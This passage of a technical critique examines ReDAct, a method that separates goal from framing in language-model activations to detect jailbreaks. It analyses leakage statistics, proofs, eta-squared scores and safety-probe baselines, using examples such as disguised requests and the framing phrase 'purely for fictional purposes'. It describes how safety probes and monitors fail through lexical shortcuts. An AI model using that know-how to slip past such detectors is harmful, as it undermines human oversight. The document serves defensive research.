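It matters whether the component was switched on, because it is the only part of the design that directly penalizes information about the wrong factor. But a classifier's failure during training is weak evidence that the information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to read sentiment from tweets while an adversarial classifier tried to predict a demographic label of the tweet's author. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the 50% expected from guessing. A fresh classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data after the network's training ended, reached 56.0%. On new tweets it reached 59.7%, compared with 64.5% without adversarial training, so the method removed some of the information. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*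 (2026) reports the same pattern in a different field. After adversarial training, a simple logistic regression still recovered much of what the training was meant to suppress.

### Controlled leakage

Farzam and colleagues call the average squared inner product the "alignment leakage statistic":

$$\Delta_{\text{orth}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\langle v_g, v_f\rangle^2\right].$$

A module has $\delta$-controlled leakage if this statistic is no larger than some budget $\delta$. The name is misleading because the statistic measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, not how much information they share.

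Two small examples show the difference. Let $g$ and $f$ again be +1 or −1, standing for the goal and the framing. First, suppose $v_g = (g, 0)$ and $v_f = (0, g)$. Their inner product is always zero, so the statistic indicates no leakage, even though the "framing" representation is an exact copy of the goal stored in a different coordinate. Now suppose that each representation is a single number, $v_g = g$ and $v_f = f$, and that goals and framings are unrelated. Neither number can be used to predict the other, but their product is always +1 or −1, so the statistic is 1, the highest possible value for vectors of length 1.

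Orthogonality guarantees independence under special conditions. A lemma in *CausalAdv* (2021) proves this when the underlying representation is normally distributed, both parts are linear functions of it (with independent noise allowed in one), and the definition of "orthogonal" accounts for the data's covariance. ReDAct's heads are nonlinear, its goals and framings are separate categories, and its inner product ignores the covariance. Researchers use orthogonality anyway because it takes little computation. *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (2026) explicitly uses it as a practical substitute for minimizing shared information, which is intractable to calculate directly, and adds other constraints.

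The failure also happens in trained networks. Burns, Sarna and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement without Autoencoding*, pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and trained two heads with InfoNCE and an orthogonality penalty, hoping that one would represent the digit and the other the background. In their most accurate version, each head learned both factors. The first identified the digit 88.0% of the time and the background 56.9%, and the second identified the digit 82.2% of the time and the background 60.0%. Guessing would give 10%, since there were ten classes of each. A network trained with the labels did separate the factors. One half of its representation scored 97.3% on digits and 10.1% on backgrounds, and the other half scored 11.7% on digits and 64.5% on backgrounds.

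Burns and colleagues warn that one head can satisfy the penalty by becoming a rotation of the other, as $(g, 0)$ and $(0, g)$ are. Their task was harder than ReDAct's in one respect, because the two images in each pair shared both digit and background, which gave no training signal for how to divide the information between the heads. Goal pairs and framing pairs do provide that signal, so ReDAct should do better, but the improvement would come from the pairs and not from the orthogonality penalty.

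Besides their mistaken inference that awkward combinations of goal and framing make some leakage unavoidable, Farzam and colleagues give two reasons for not driving their statistic to zero:

- With limited data and a limited network, a strong penalty could make the heads worse at representing their own factors and at reconstruction.
- It could remove "interaction signals" that help to detect disguised requests. A film scene that insists on exact quantities of stain remover might be an innocent example, since the odd thing about it is the combination.

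The first reason is plausible but depends on the length of the vectors. If each head can leave half of its coordinates unused without losing information, $v_g$ can use the first half and $v_f$ the second, which makes their inner product zero. The second reason makes sense for a detector, which can use any informative signal. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) argues similarly that representations can mix their factors and still work well for later tasks. But if $v_f$ keeps information about how the framing fits the goal, it doesn't represent only framing, and its success at detection can't show that framing alone was enough.

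Proposition C.2 is meant to show that training keeps the statistic under control. It states that

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{orth}} \leq \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\lambda_{\text{orth}}},$$

where the hat marks an estimate from a batch. The proof takes one line. The total loss is $\lambda_{\text{orth}}\hat{\Delta}_{\text{orth}}$ plus terms that can't be negative, so $\lambda_{\text{orth}}\hat{\Delta}_{\text{orth}}$ can't exceed the total.

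With $\lambda_{\text{orth}} = 0.5$, the bound is twice the total loss. The statistic cannot exceed 1 for vectors of length 1, so the bound adds no information once the loss reaches 0.5. Farzam and colleagues write the reconstruction loss as a sum of squared errors over the whole activation, so an error of only 0.02 in each of Llama-3-8B's 4,096 numbers contributes 1.6 to the loss and raises the bound to at least 3.3. Even a tight bound would only limit alignment, so it would not rule out $(g, 0)$ or $(0, g)$, which have none.

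### What Proposition 4.2 guarantees

Farzam and colleagues have a second and more ambitious result. Proposition 4.2 says that with unlimited data, a temperature approaching zero, positive weights on the orthogonality and reconstruction terms, and a flexible enough decoder, any module that minimizes the total loss satisfies

$$I(G; v_g) = H(G), \qquad I(F; v_f) = H(F).$$

Here $H(G)$ is the entropy of the goal, the average information needed to specify it, and $I(G; v_g)$ is the information that $v_g$ gives about the goal. For three equally common household goals, both sides would be about 1.58 bits. In plain terms, someone could always name the goal from $v_g$ and the framing from $v_f$.

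This is the first of the four meanings of "separate", that both factors are readable. The proposition doesn't limit $I(F; v_g)$, the information about framing in the goal representation, so it doesn't establish the second meaning, exclusivity. If the activation determines both the goal and the framing, two heads that each copy the whole activation would satisfy both equations.

You might hope that the loss terms supply the exclusivity that the proposition leaves out. They don't have to. Let $v_g$ be an arrow of length 1, pointing in the following directions for the nine household prompts:

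| | Wine stain | Squeaky hinge | Drooping basil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | 350° | 110° | 230° |
| **Film scene** | 0° | 120° | 240° |
| **Anxious guest** | 10° | 130° | 250° |

Arrows with the same goal are at most 20° apart, and arrows with different goals are at least 100° apart. The right partner is therefore always much closer than any wrong candidate, and at ReDAct's temperature of 0.1 with seven wrong candidates, the contrastive loss never exceeds about 0.0001. But every prompt has its own angle, so $v_g$ reveals the framing as well as the goal.

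We can build $v_f$ the same way with the roles reversed, so that framing sets the main direction and goal sets the small offset. If we place $v_f$ in two further coordinates, its inner product with $v_g$ is exactly zero. If goal and framing determine the activation, as the theory assumes, a flexible decoder can rebuild it perfectly. All of the core loss terms are then at or near their minimum, even though both representations contain both goal and framing. Removing the offsets would improve each contrastive loss by only about 0.0001, so there is little training pressure to remove them. The adversarial classifier would matter a great deal here because it could detect the offsets.

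### Can the proof's conditions hold together?

The proof of Proposition 4.2 relies on the fact that, as the temperature falls to zero, the contrastive loss vanishes only if the anchor is more similar to its correct partner than to any wrong candidate. Suppose two different goals sometimes produced the same $v_g$. In a large enough batch, some wrong candidate would then have the same vector as the anchor. If all vectors have the same length, no partner can be more similar to the anchor than an identical vector, so the loss couldn't vanish. For the loss to vanish, different goals must therefore produce different vectors.

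That argument works, but it has requirements that the proposition doesn't state. The activation must determine the goal, which rules out the activation at the token "Write". The vectors must have equal length, which the proof assumes but the published loss doesn't enforce. The argument also needs a batch that grows without limit, whereas ReDAct compares each anchor with at most seven wrong candidates.

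The proof is also in tension with the argument that leakage can never be zero. According to the proof, the contrastive loss must vanish at the minimum because the total loss is a sum of terms that can't be negative. This follows if one setting of the module can bring every term to zero. But if the orthogonality loss always stays positive, as Farzam and colleagues claim a page later, the minimum may be a compromise between the terms, and the proof would have to show that the contrastive loss still vanishes there. The arrows suggest that the claim of unavoidable leakage is the one that fails. On the household grid, all the terms can approach zero together as the temperature falls, so the proposition can hold.

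The proof gives the anchor's partner the same goal and an "independent" framing. This framing only has to be a fresh choice from those that go with the goal, so the proof allows some combinations, such as the eulogy about a squeaky hinge, to be impossible.

### Proofs that do cover exclusivity

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves the stronger result for related methods. It studies pairs of images made by altering one original, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. It calls whatever stays the same "content" and whatever may change "style". A representation block-identifies the content if it "contains all and only information about" it. Formally, the learned representation $\hat{c}$ must equal $h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$ of the true content $c$. Proposition 4.2 does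 not establish the "only" part.

Their theorem closest to ReDAct concerns the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the two members of a pair and $g$ is the encoder. The first term is zero only if both members get exactly the same representation, so it would penalize the 20° differences in the table of arrows. The second rewards a varied output and so prevents the encoder from giving every image the same representation. InfoNCE approximates this loss when the number of wrong candidates is very large.

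The theorem allows style to depend on content, which suits prompts, where an anxious tone goes with some goals more than others. Its remaining assumptions are harder to meet:

| Assumption | How goal pairs compare |
|---|---|
| Both members of a pair have identical content | True only if the rewrite kept the goal |
| Content and style vary continuously, and essentially all combinations are possible | Goals are separate categories, and some combinations make no sense |
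| A smooth, invertible process turns content and style into the observation | An early token's activation may not contain the goal |
| Every aspect of style has some chance of changing, and can move to any nearby value | GPT-4.1 may leave the same aspects of framing unchanged every time |
| The representation has as many dimensions as the content | Nobody knows how many dimensions a goal has |

The last assumption matters in practice. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave an encoder more dimensions than the content needed, it used the spare ones for style, because that made the output more varied. ReDAct's mask should weaken this effect, since it never pushes apart two prompts with the same goal. But Farzam and colleagues gave $v_g$ and $v_f$ the same number of dimensions for simplicity, without estimating how many each factor needs.

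In simulations with five content variables and five style variables, the learned representation predicted content almost perfectly ($R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00). It predicted almost nothing about style ($R^2$ = 0.07) when content and style were unrelated and all the style variables changed within each pair. When style depended on content, the $R^2$ for style rose to 0.80. This could happen even if the encoder worked, because correlated factors partly predict each other however well a module separates them. A probe that recovers framing from $v_g$ may therefore be detecting either leakage or a correlation between goal and framing in the prompts.

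Experiments with rendered images by von Kügelgen and colleagues also show that a pair can vary more, or less, than its designer intended. Both images in a pair always showed the same class of object, such as a teapot or a hare. Yet when the encoder was trained with colour changes alone, a classifier could identify the class only 42% of the time. Adding small crops raised this to 100%, apparently because the crops disrupted easier features that the encoder had been matching instead. The researchers conclude that the choice of alterations implicitly defines what counts as content and what as style.

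### When "style" turned out to be grammar

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, wanted to find out which features of a text, such as formality or directness, change its readers' behaviour. This required separating what the text says from how it says it. They trained an encoder on text embeddings, vectors that each summarize a whole text, with a reconstruction loss and two paired losses. The content loss is the squared distance between the content representations of two texts with the same content, and the style loss is the squared distance between the style representations of two texts with the same style. They also suggest an optional loss to encourage all combinations of content and style.

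The paper includes a proof that if the reconstruction, content and style losses are all zero, each representation depends only on its own factor. The proof assumes that content and style are independent and that together they determine the embedding. In the household prompts, a content loss of zero forces $v_g$ to be the same whether the stain appears in a film scene, a plea or a plain question, so the framing can't be recovered from $v_g$. Similarly, a style loss of zero forces $v_f$ to be the same for different goals with the same framing, so the goal can't be recovered from $v_f$. A reconstruction loss of zero ensures that the two together still identify the prompt. The arrows that satisfied InfoNCE would not meet the zero-loss condition, because a 20° gap gives a squared distance of 0.12.

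The method worked when those assumptions were nearly true. Wibisono and Wang wrote short reviews, such as "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless", that paired foods and drinks with positive and negative adjectives in every combination. Probes on the content representation identified the kind of item with an accuracy of 1.0 and the sentiment with an accuracy of 0.53, close to guessing. Probes on the style representation scored 0.52 for the kind of item and 1.0 for the sentiment. Two existing style embeddings, by contrast, revealed the kind of item with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.97.

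They then tried 20,000 real news headlines. The language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote each headline twice. One version had to keep the content but completely change the style. The other had to keep the "grammatical skeleton" but use different nouns, verbs and adjectives to make the headline about a university. For example, the model turned a headline about the Ukraine war forcing the United Arab Emirates to hedge into one about rising tuition costs forcing Canadian students to hedge.

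The reconstruction worked well, but the method didn't separate content from style. The style representation had mostly captured grammatical structure. When Wibisono and Wang combined the content of "West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce" with the style of a headline that began "How to invest in sustainable food", the decoder produced "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand". The output kept the opening "How to" and the colon from the second headline but lost the lettuce and the boasting from the first.

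The encoder had roughly learned to match grammatical skeletons, because the instructions for its pairs equated style with skeleton and matching skeletons was a good way to reduce the style loss. Wibisono and Wang similarly conclude that narrow supervision of style can lead a representation to capture surface form. They had more success with restaurant reviews, although they again kept the skeleton fixed in the same-style versions. They transferred ten reviews into 100 styles each, and nine kept their positive or negative sentiment on average across the styles. The tenth, a complaint about oversalted chicken, became favourable.

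ReDAct differs in that it works on activations inside a language model and uses InfoNCE instead of exact distances, but its framing pairs carry the same risk. GPT-4.1 had instructions to keep a prompt's style and rough length when it changed the goal. A framing head could therefore match many pairs by length, or by a stock phrase such as "purely for fictional purposes", which appears in several of the published examples. It would then score well on GoalFrameBench but might not recognize a film scene that a person had written at half the length and without the disclaimer. These shortcuts would be much less useful if several people wrote the framing pairs, agreeing on the scenario but not on the wording.

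## Measuring whether the two representations are separate

To check whether ReDAct had separated goal from framing, Farzam and colleagues used eta squared (η²), a statistic from the analysis of variance. It gives the share of the variance in a set of numbers that a set of labels accounts for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar{x}_c - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value for prompt $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the overall mean, and $\bar{x}_c$ is the mean of the $n_c$ prompts with label $c$. The result is 0 if all groups have the same mean, and 1 if the values differ between groups but not within them.

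Suppose one coordinate of $v_g$ has these values for four household prompts:

| | Wine stain | Squeaky hinge |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | 1 | 5 |
| **Film scene** | 3 | 7 |

The overall mean is 4, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The stain prompts average 2 and the hinge prompts average 6, so each goal's mean is 2 away from the overall mean. Over the four prompts, the numerator is 4 × 2² = 16, and η² for the goal is 16/20, or 0.8. If we group the same values by framing, the means are 3 and 5, each 1 away from the overall mean, and η² is 4/20, or 0.2, so this coordinate mostly reflects the goal.

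ReDAct's representations are vectors with many coordinates, and Farzam and colleagues don't explain how they combine the coordinates. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose the example has a second coordinate that is −1 for the plain requests and +1 for the film scenes, which gives it an η² of 0 for the goal and 1 for the framing. Averaging η² over the two coordinates gives 0.4 for the goal and 0.6 for the framing. Pooling the sums of squares first, which gives more weight to coordinates that vary more, gives 16/24 = 0.67 for the goal and 8/24 = 0.33 for the framing. The paper also doesn't specify which layer the scores come from, or whether they were computed on the training prompts.

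A low η² doesn't prove that information is absent, either. In the nine-arrow example from the discussion of Proposition 4.2, the goal sets an arrow's main direction and the framing turns it by up to 10°. The three plain requests point to 350°, 110° and 230°. These directions are evenly spaced, so the arrows average to zero, as do those for the film scenes and the pleas. η² for the framing is therefore exactly 0, however you combine the coordinates, even though you can tell each arrow's framing from its angle.

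### ReDAct's scores

Farzam and colleagues calculated four scores for each of eight language models. If the separation worked, $v_g$ should have a higher score for goal than for framing, and $v_f$ the reverse.

| Model | Goal in $v_g$ | Framing in $v_g$ | Framing in $v_f$ | Goal in $v_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
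| Vicuna-13B | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B (main text) | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B (appendix) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The goal representation looks reasonably good. Excluding Mistral, the goal score in $v_g$ exceeds the framing score by 0.07 to 0.30. The framing representation is much less convincing, since the framing score in $v_f$ exceeds the goal score by only 0.02 to 0.09, and the scores have no error bars. For Llama-3-8B, the two scores in $v_f$ add up to just 0.40. Much of the variation in $v_f$ probably reflects something else, such as the particular wording or the interaction between a goal and its framing.

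Farzam and colleagues report two incompatible sets of figures for Mistral-7B in the first version of their preprint, dated 23 February 2026. In the main text, Mistral fits the general pattern. In the appendix, the goal score is 0.26 in both representations, and $v_f$ is slightly more associated with the goal than with the framing. This contradicts the appendix's statement that the intended associations are consistently stronger. The abstract in the ICLR 2026 conference listing, where the work is titled *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks*, has no figures that could resolve the discrepancy. Farzam and colleagues mention trouble getting ReDAct's training to converge on some layers of Mistral and Llama-3, so the two sets may come from different layers or training runs, but that is a guess. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, Mistral shouldn't count as evidence of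 separation.

Qwen2-0.5B, by far the smallest model, has the highest goal score, which is also a little suspicious. A few telltale words may be enough to recognize a goal in GoalFrameBench without much understanding.

### How much of η² is chance

η² is almost always above zero, even for meaningless labels. There are three ways to split the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 into two pairs, and they give an η² of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The average is one third. In general, if you assign $k$ labels at random to $n$ prompts, the expected value is

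$$\mathbb{E}[\eta^2] = \frac{k-1}{n-1}.$$

The chance level is negligible with two labels and thousands of prompts, but GoalFrameBench has many labels. If the 983 bare goals are all distinct and the 6,269 prompts contain no other goals, the chance level for goal is 982/6,268, or about 0.16. The reported goal scores in $v_f$ are mostly 0.18 to 0.20, so nearly all of that apparent leakage could be chance.

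Farzam and colleagues don't report how many distinct goals or framings they used, so this is an inference from the published counts. Some of the bare goals may be duplicates. If the list of 86,824 goal pairs is complete, there must be at least about 219 goals, because fewer would produce more pairs. With 219 goals, the chance level would be only 0.03.

Omega squared (ω²) is a standard correction. For large samples it is very close to

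$$\omega^2 \approx \frac{\eta^2 - c}{1 - c}, \qquad c = \frac{k-1}{n-1}.$$

For Llama-3-8B with 983 goals, the correction lowers the goal score from 0.37 to 0.25 in $v_g$ and from 0.18 to 0.03 in $v_f$, which makes the separation look better than it does in the raw scores. With 219 goals, the corrected scores are 0.35 and 0.15.

The correction matters most for $v_f$, where the raw lead is very small. Goal and framing may have different numbers of labels and therefore different chance levels. If there were 983 goals and 220 framings, the corrected scores in Llama-3-8B's $v_f$ would be 0.19 for framing and 0.03 for goal, and the separation would clearly have succeeded. With 220 goals and 900 framings, they would be 0.09 for framing and 0.15 for goal, so the "framing representation" would encode the goal more than the framing. We can't determine from the published figures which case is closer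 to the truth.

Researchers can also estimate the chance level by shuffling the labels many times and recalculating the statistic. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *StateSwap* for two framings of multiple-choice questions, one asking which options are correct and the other asking which are incorrect. They scored how well the activations separated the two framings by averaging the largest differences across many slices of the activation. Selecting the largest differences produces a positive score even from noise, so they shuffled the framing labels ten times and recalculated the score each time. The shuffled scores stayed low at every layer, while the true labels produced a distinct peak.

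That result rules out an artefact of the scoring method as an explanation, but not a difference in vocabulary. The two instructions contain different words, and shuffling the labels removes the effect of those words along with the effect of any other difference between them.

When the prompts form a grid, shuffling the framing labels freely can set the chance level too high. In the four-value example, a free shuffle can put both stain prompts in one group, so the large difference between goals counts as a framing effect. The chance level is then one third, above the framing's η² of 0.2. Shuffling framing labels only between prompts with the same goal gives either 0.2 or 0, with an average of 0.1. The observed 0.2 is above this average, but four values are far too few to conclude anything from it.

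ReDAct's module has about nine million weights, so it might memorize which of a few thousand prompts belong together. Farzam and colleagues could test for this by shuffling the labels before training, building false pairs from them, and training a new module on those pairs. If η² for the false labels were still high on the training prompts, memorization would be a plausible explanation for the real scores too. Shuffling the labels after training wouldn't reveal this. The test would take no more compute than the original training. They say that training reduced leakage compared with a randomly initialized module, but they give no figures.

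### What a trained probe can show

The arrows show why researchers should supplement η² with probes. To look for leakage, a researcher would train one classifier to predict the framing from $v_g$ and another to predict the goal from $v_f$. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, probing began as a way to test what a simple linear classifier could read from a frozen model's activations, and researchers later adapted it into safety monitors. Unlike a monitor, which only has to work, a diagnostic probe is meant to help researchers learn something about the model.

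A flexible probe can find a distinction that the language model doesn't compute. Suppose an activation stores the goal as $g$ and the framing as $f$, each +1 or −1, and label a prompt "odd" if $g \times f = -1$. If $g = +1$ for the stain and $f = +1$ for the plea, the odd prompts are the plain question about the stain and the plea about the hinge. A small neural network can learn this label perfectly by multiplying the two numbers, even if nothing in the language model multiplies them. Its success would show only that the activation contains both $g$ and $f$, because the probe would have done the multiplication.

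A linear probe can't compute that product from $g$ and $f$ alone, but it can also memorize its training labels. A Llama-3-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe with a bias term can fit any labels on up to 4,097 training prompts unless their activations happen to be affinely dependent, and only its accuracy on new prompts is informative.

There are several ways to work out where a probe's accuracy comes from:

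- **Control tasks**, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. Suppose a probe is meant to tell whether a household goal involves a repair. The researcher also gives every goal an arbitrary label by tossing a coin, keeps that label in all framings, and trains a second probe on some framings to predict it in the others. If the first probe scores 95% and the second 90%, recognizing individual goals could account for most of the success. If the second scores 55%, it couldn't.
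- **Untrained-model baselines** repeat the experiment on a transformer with random weights. Its activations still depend on the words of the prompt, so a probe might well detect "wine" or "script" in them. Any accuracy it reaches can't come from something the language model learned.
- **Lexical baselines**, which see only the words, show how much of the task needs no understanding of the sentence.
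- **Held-out templates** test whether the probe depends on particular phrasings. For the household prompts, all the training film scenes might begin "Write a film scene in which", while the test scenes begin with a stage direction.

None of these shows that the model *uses* the information, but they do rule out some less interesting explanations for a high score.

### When probes learned the sentence pattern

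*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a study of harmful-request detectors, shows how much these controls can matter. The researchers trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer activation in seven language models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each classifier learned to distinguish one dataset of harmful requests from one of harmless requests. Accuracy was above 98% on unseen prompts from the same datasets.

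They then took classifiers trained on one harmless dataset and either of two harmful ones, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. Accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 43.4% on the two harmful test sets and from 79.2% to 95.2% on the harmless one. Wang and colleagues describe the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, although some on the harmless set were only 4 or 5 points.

Each test set contained only one kind of request, so an accuracy of 0% on a harmful test set means that the classifier called every request in it harmless. The classifier failed as a safety filter, but this doesn't show that the activations had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The classifier may still have given harmful requests higher scores than harmless ones, with all of the scores below its threshold.

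Wang and colleagues next compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short phrases. On the familiar datasets, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so the datasets were easy to tell apart by vocabulary. But two methods that both score near the maximum could be using the same cues or completely different ones.

In the most informative experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replaced the harmful content of the requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, producing requests such as "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly identified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests to change their sentence patterns, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

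In the terms used here, the first rewrite changes the goal and keeps much of the framing, while the second changes the framing and keeps the goal. The results for Llama-3.1-8B with one of the harmful datasets fit into a small grid:

| | Original sentence pattern | New sentence pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 99.5% correct | Not tested |
| **Harmless request** | 20.6% correct | 96.0% correct |

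The bottom row is good evidence that the classifier responded to more than harmfulness, since both cells contain harmless requests. However, the empty cell limits what we can conclude from the recovery in accuracy. These classifiers tended to call unfamiliar text harmless, so any paraphrase might have raised their accuracy on harmless requests. We would have much stronger evidence that they depended on the sentence pattern if they also missed paraphrased harmful requests.

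The first rewrite must also have made some of the requests strange. GPT-4o was told to use replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and one suggested replacement was "lauder clothes". The classifiers could have flagged these requests partly for being strange, and the paraphrase may have helped by turning them into normal English.

Wang and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Two other types of classifier, tested on one model, also scored only 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites. Probes on the first, middle and last layers were only 23% to 46% accurate on an unfamiliar harmful dataset. On familiar data, even the first-layer probes reached 94% to 98%, which again suggests that the task needed little deep processing. When the researchers asked three of the language models whether requests were harmful, 96.5% to 100% of the answers were correct, so the models could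 make the distinction when asked, even though the probes had failed to detect it.

They also found that the classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". This result seems to depend heavily on the probe. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested differently constructed probes on harmless prompts from the same collection, XSTest, and they wrongly flagged at most 1.2%.

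### Do activations add anything to the words?

Schwarz's main experiment is a better test of this question than two near-perfect scores. It uses pairs of requests on the same topic and with a similar structure, one harmful and one legitimate, after a manual review of every pair. Schwarz measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The main set of 70 pairs produced these results:

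| Training and test data | Activation probes | Lexical baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on broad datasets | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| Trained on broad datasets, tested on matched pairs | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Trained on matched pairs, tested on held-out pairs | 0.980–0.995 | 0.954–0.955 |

In the first row, the lexical baselines do nearly as well as the activation probes, as Wang and colleagues found. In the second row, both do worse, but the lexical baselines fall almost to chance while the activation probes remain useful. The activations therefore contain information beyond the vocabulary the baselines had learned. In the third row, the lexical baselines again do nearly as well as the probes, even though the pairs were matched by topic. Apparently the harmful prompts were still worded in characteristically different ways from the legitimate ones.

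The second row also shows that a probe can rank requests well even when its threshold is wrong. Within each pair, the activation probes ranked the harmful request above the harmless one 83% to 93% of the time, but at the thresholds set on the broad datasets, they flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests. These thresholds were too low, whereas Wang and colleagues' classifiers erred in the opposite direction.

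*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for activations on new data. On harmful requests from an outside source, its probes had an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a lexical baseline. I take this result and Schwarz's second row as reasons not to read *False Sense of Security* as proof that probes only ever learn surface patterns.

 Parity on familiar data says little about what happens on unfamiliar data, so a lexical baseline needs testing on both.

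Li and colleagues also found shortcuts in their own earlier data. Some prompts included item numbers that correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both the training and test sets. They fixed the numbering and kept all copies of a request on the same side of the split. In another experiment, which varied the persona in the conversation, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 for Llama-3.1-8B. In only one of the four model families did a probe beat length.

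A weak baseline can also make a probe look better than it is. Li and colleagues' probes beat a detector of stock refusal phrases by about 0.40 AUROC in one scenario, but beat the best dedicated safety classifier by only 0.018 at recognizing harmful requests.

### Which controls GoalFrameBench includes

GoalFrameBench avoids the most obvious flaw in the datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, because its harmful and harmless goals appear in similar framings. Several other controls are missing from the published results:

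| Control | Status for GoalFrameBench and ReDAct |
|---|---|
| Harmless goals in the framings of harmful prompts | Part of the design |
| The same goal in several framings | Part of the design |
| Lexical and length baselines for the goal and framing labels | Not reported |
| Held-out goals and framings | Some goal categories held out when calibrating the detector, but no such split reported for η² |
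| Prompts from other writers | Not reported for η² |
| Shuffled labels and untrained language models | Not reported |
| Fresh probes for framing in $v_g$ and goal in $v_f$ | Not reported |

The first two controls differ from the tests in *False Sense of Security* because ReDAct trains on its rewrites, whereas Wang and colleagues used theirs to test finished classifiers. A good score on the same kind of rewrite could therefore mean that ReDAct has learned patterns in GPT-4.1's writing.

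A length baseline would be especially useful for framing, because the framing head may be matching many pairs by length alone.

A strong lexical baseline for the goal labels wouldn't be a flaw in itself, since people usually mention wine when they ask about wine stains. The test needs prompts that avoid the usual words. If a word-based classifier trained on prompts containing "red wine" and "tablecloth" fails on "the merlot has gone all over Grandma's good linen", but $v_g$ still places that prompt with the other stain requests, then $v_g$ has captured more than the vocabulary.

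## Where goal and framing signals appear across the layers

ReDAct has a separate module for each layer, so Farzam and colleagues could compare the modules to see where each factor shows up most clearly. They report that the goal and framing signals peak at different layers and that ReDAct trains faster on layers near the output. In the main text, they take the different peaks as a sign that language models process goal and framing "through distinct pathways". They are more cautious in the appendix, where they present the patterns as pointers for future research and leave a rigorous investigation to later work.

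### The layer profiles

The profiles cover only the second half of each model, which for Llama-2-7B means layers 17 to 32. Farzam and colleagues used bar charts to show η² for the goal in $v_g$ and for the framing in $v_f$ at each of these layers. In the text, they don't name the peak layers or say which factor peaks first.

Goal and framing peaking on different layers is weak evidence on its own. If both profiles were flat and small random differences between training runs decided which of the 16 bars was tallest, the two peaks would fall on different layers 15 times out of 16. They would differ in all eight models about 60% of the time. A consistent order would be much stronger evidence, because with flat profiles the same factor would peak first in all eight models less than 1% of the time.

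Farzam and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, which would show how much the bars vary by chance. For Llama-3-8B, five runs on each of 16 layers would take about 320 GPU-hours. The chance level of η² is less concerning because it is presumably the same at every layer and so can't produce a peak by itself.

The charts also leave out the two leakage scores, which measure framing in $v_g$ and goal in $v_f$. For example, $v_g$ might score 0.40 for the goal and 0.35 for the framing at one layer, and 0.35 and 0.10 at another. The first layer would have the taller bar, but the second would separate the factors far better. The charts therefore show where each representation is most strongly associated with its own factor, which may not be where the two factors are best separated.

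Farzam and colleagues left out the first half of the layers because they think early layers handle low-level structure. That is a reasonable guess about where to look first, but it means the tallest bar is only the peak of the second half. Shi's study of rule and consequence questions found framing signals at 34 to 47% of depth, which these charts omit. If framing in Llama-2-7B were clearest at layer 13, the tallest bar would still be at a later layer.

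### Why later layers might train faster

The second finding does include early layers. Farzam and colleagues plotted the training loss at early, middle and late layers. The loss settled quickly for modules near the output but took many more steps for those near the input. Because they had already trained modules for early layers, extending the η² profiles to the first half of the layers would have taken little extra computation.

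Goal and framing seem to become easier to separate as the prompt passes through the network. This is plausible because, after the first layer, the activation at "tablecloth" has had only one round of attention to collect information from the rest of the film prompt, including the mentions of the butler and the maid. After 20 layers, it may contain a much fuller summary of the request. This explanation is described in the appendix as speculative, and there are others.

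One is the size of the activations, which tends to grow with depth in transformers because each layer adds to the running sum. Size affects ReDAct's training even when the information is the same. Suppose a late layer has the same activations as an early layer, but ten times larger. At the start of training, the heads are close to linear for small inputs, so the late layer's $v_g$ would also be about ten times larger and its inner products about a hundred times larger.

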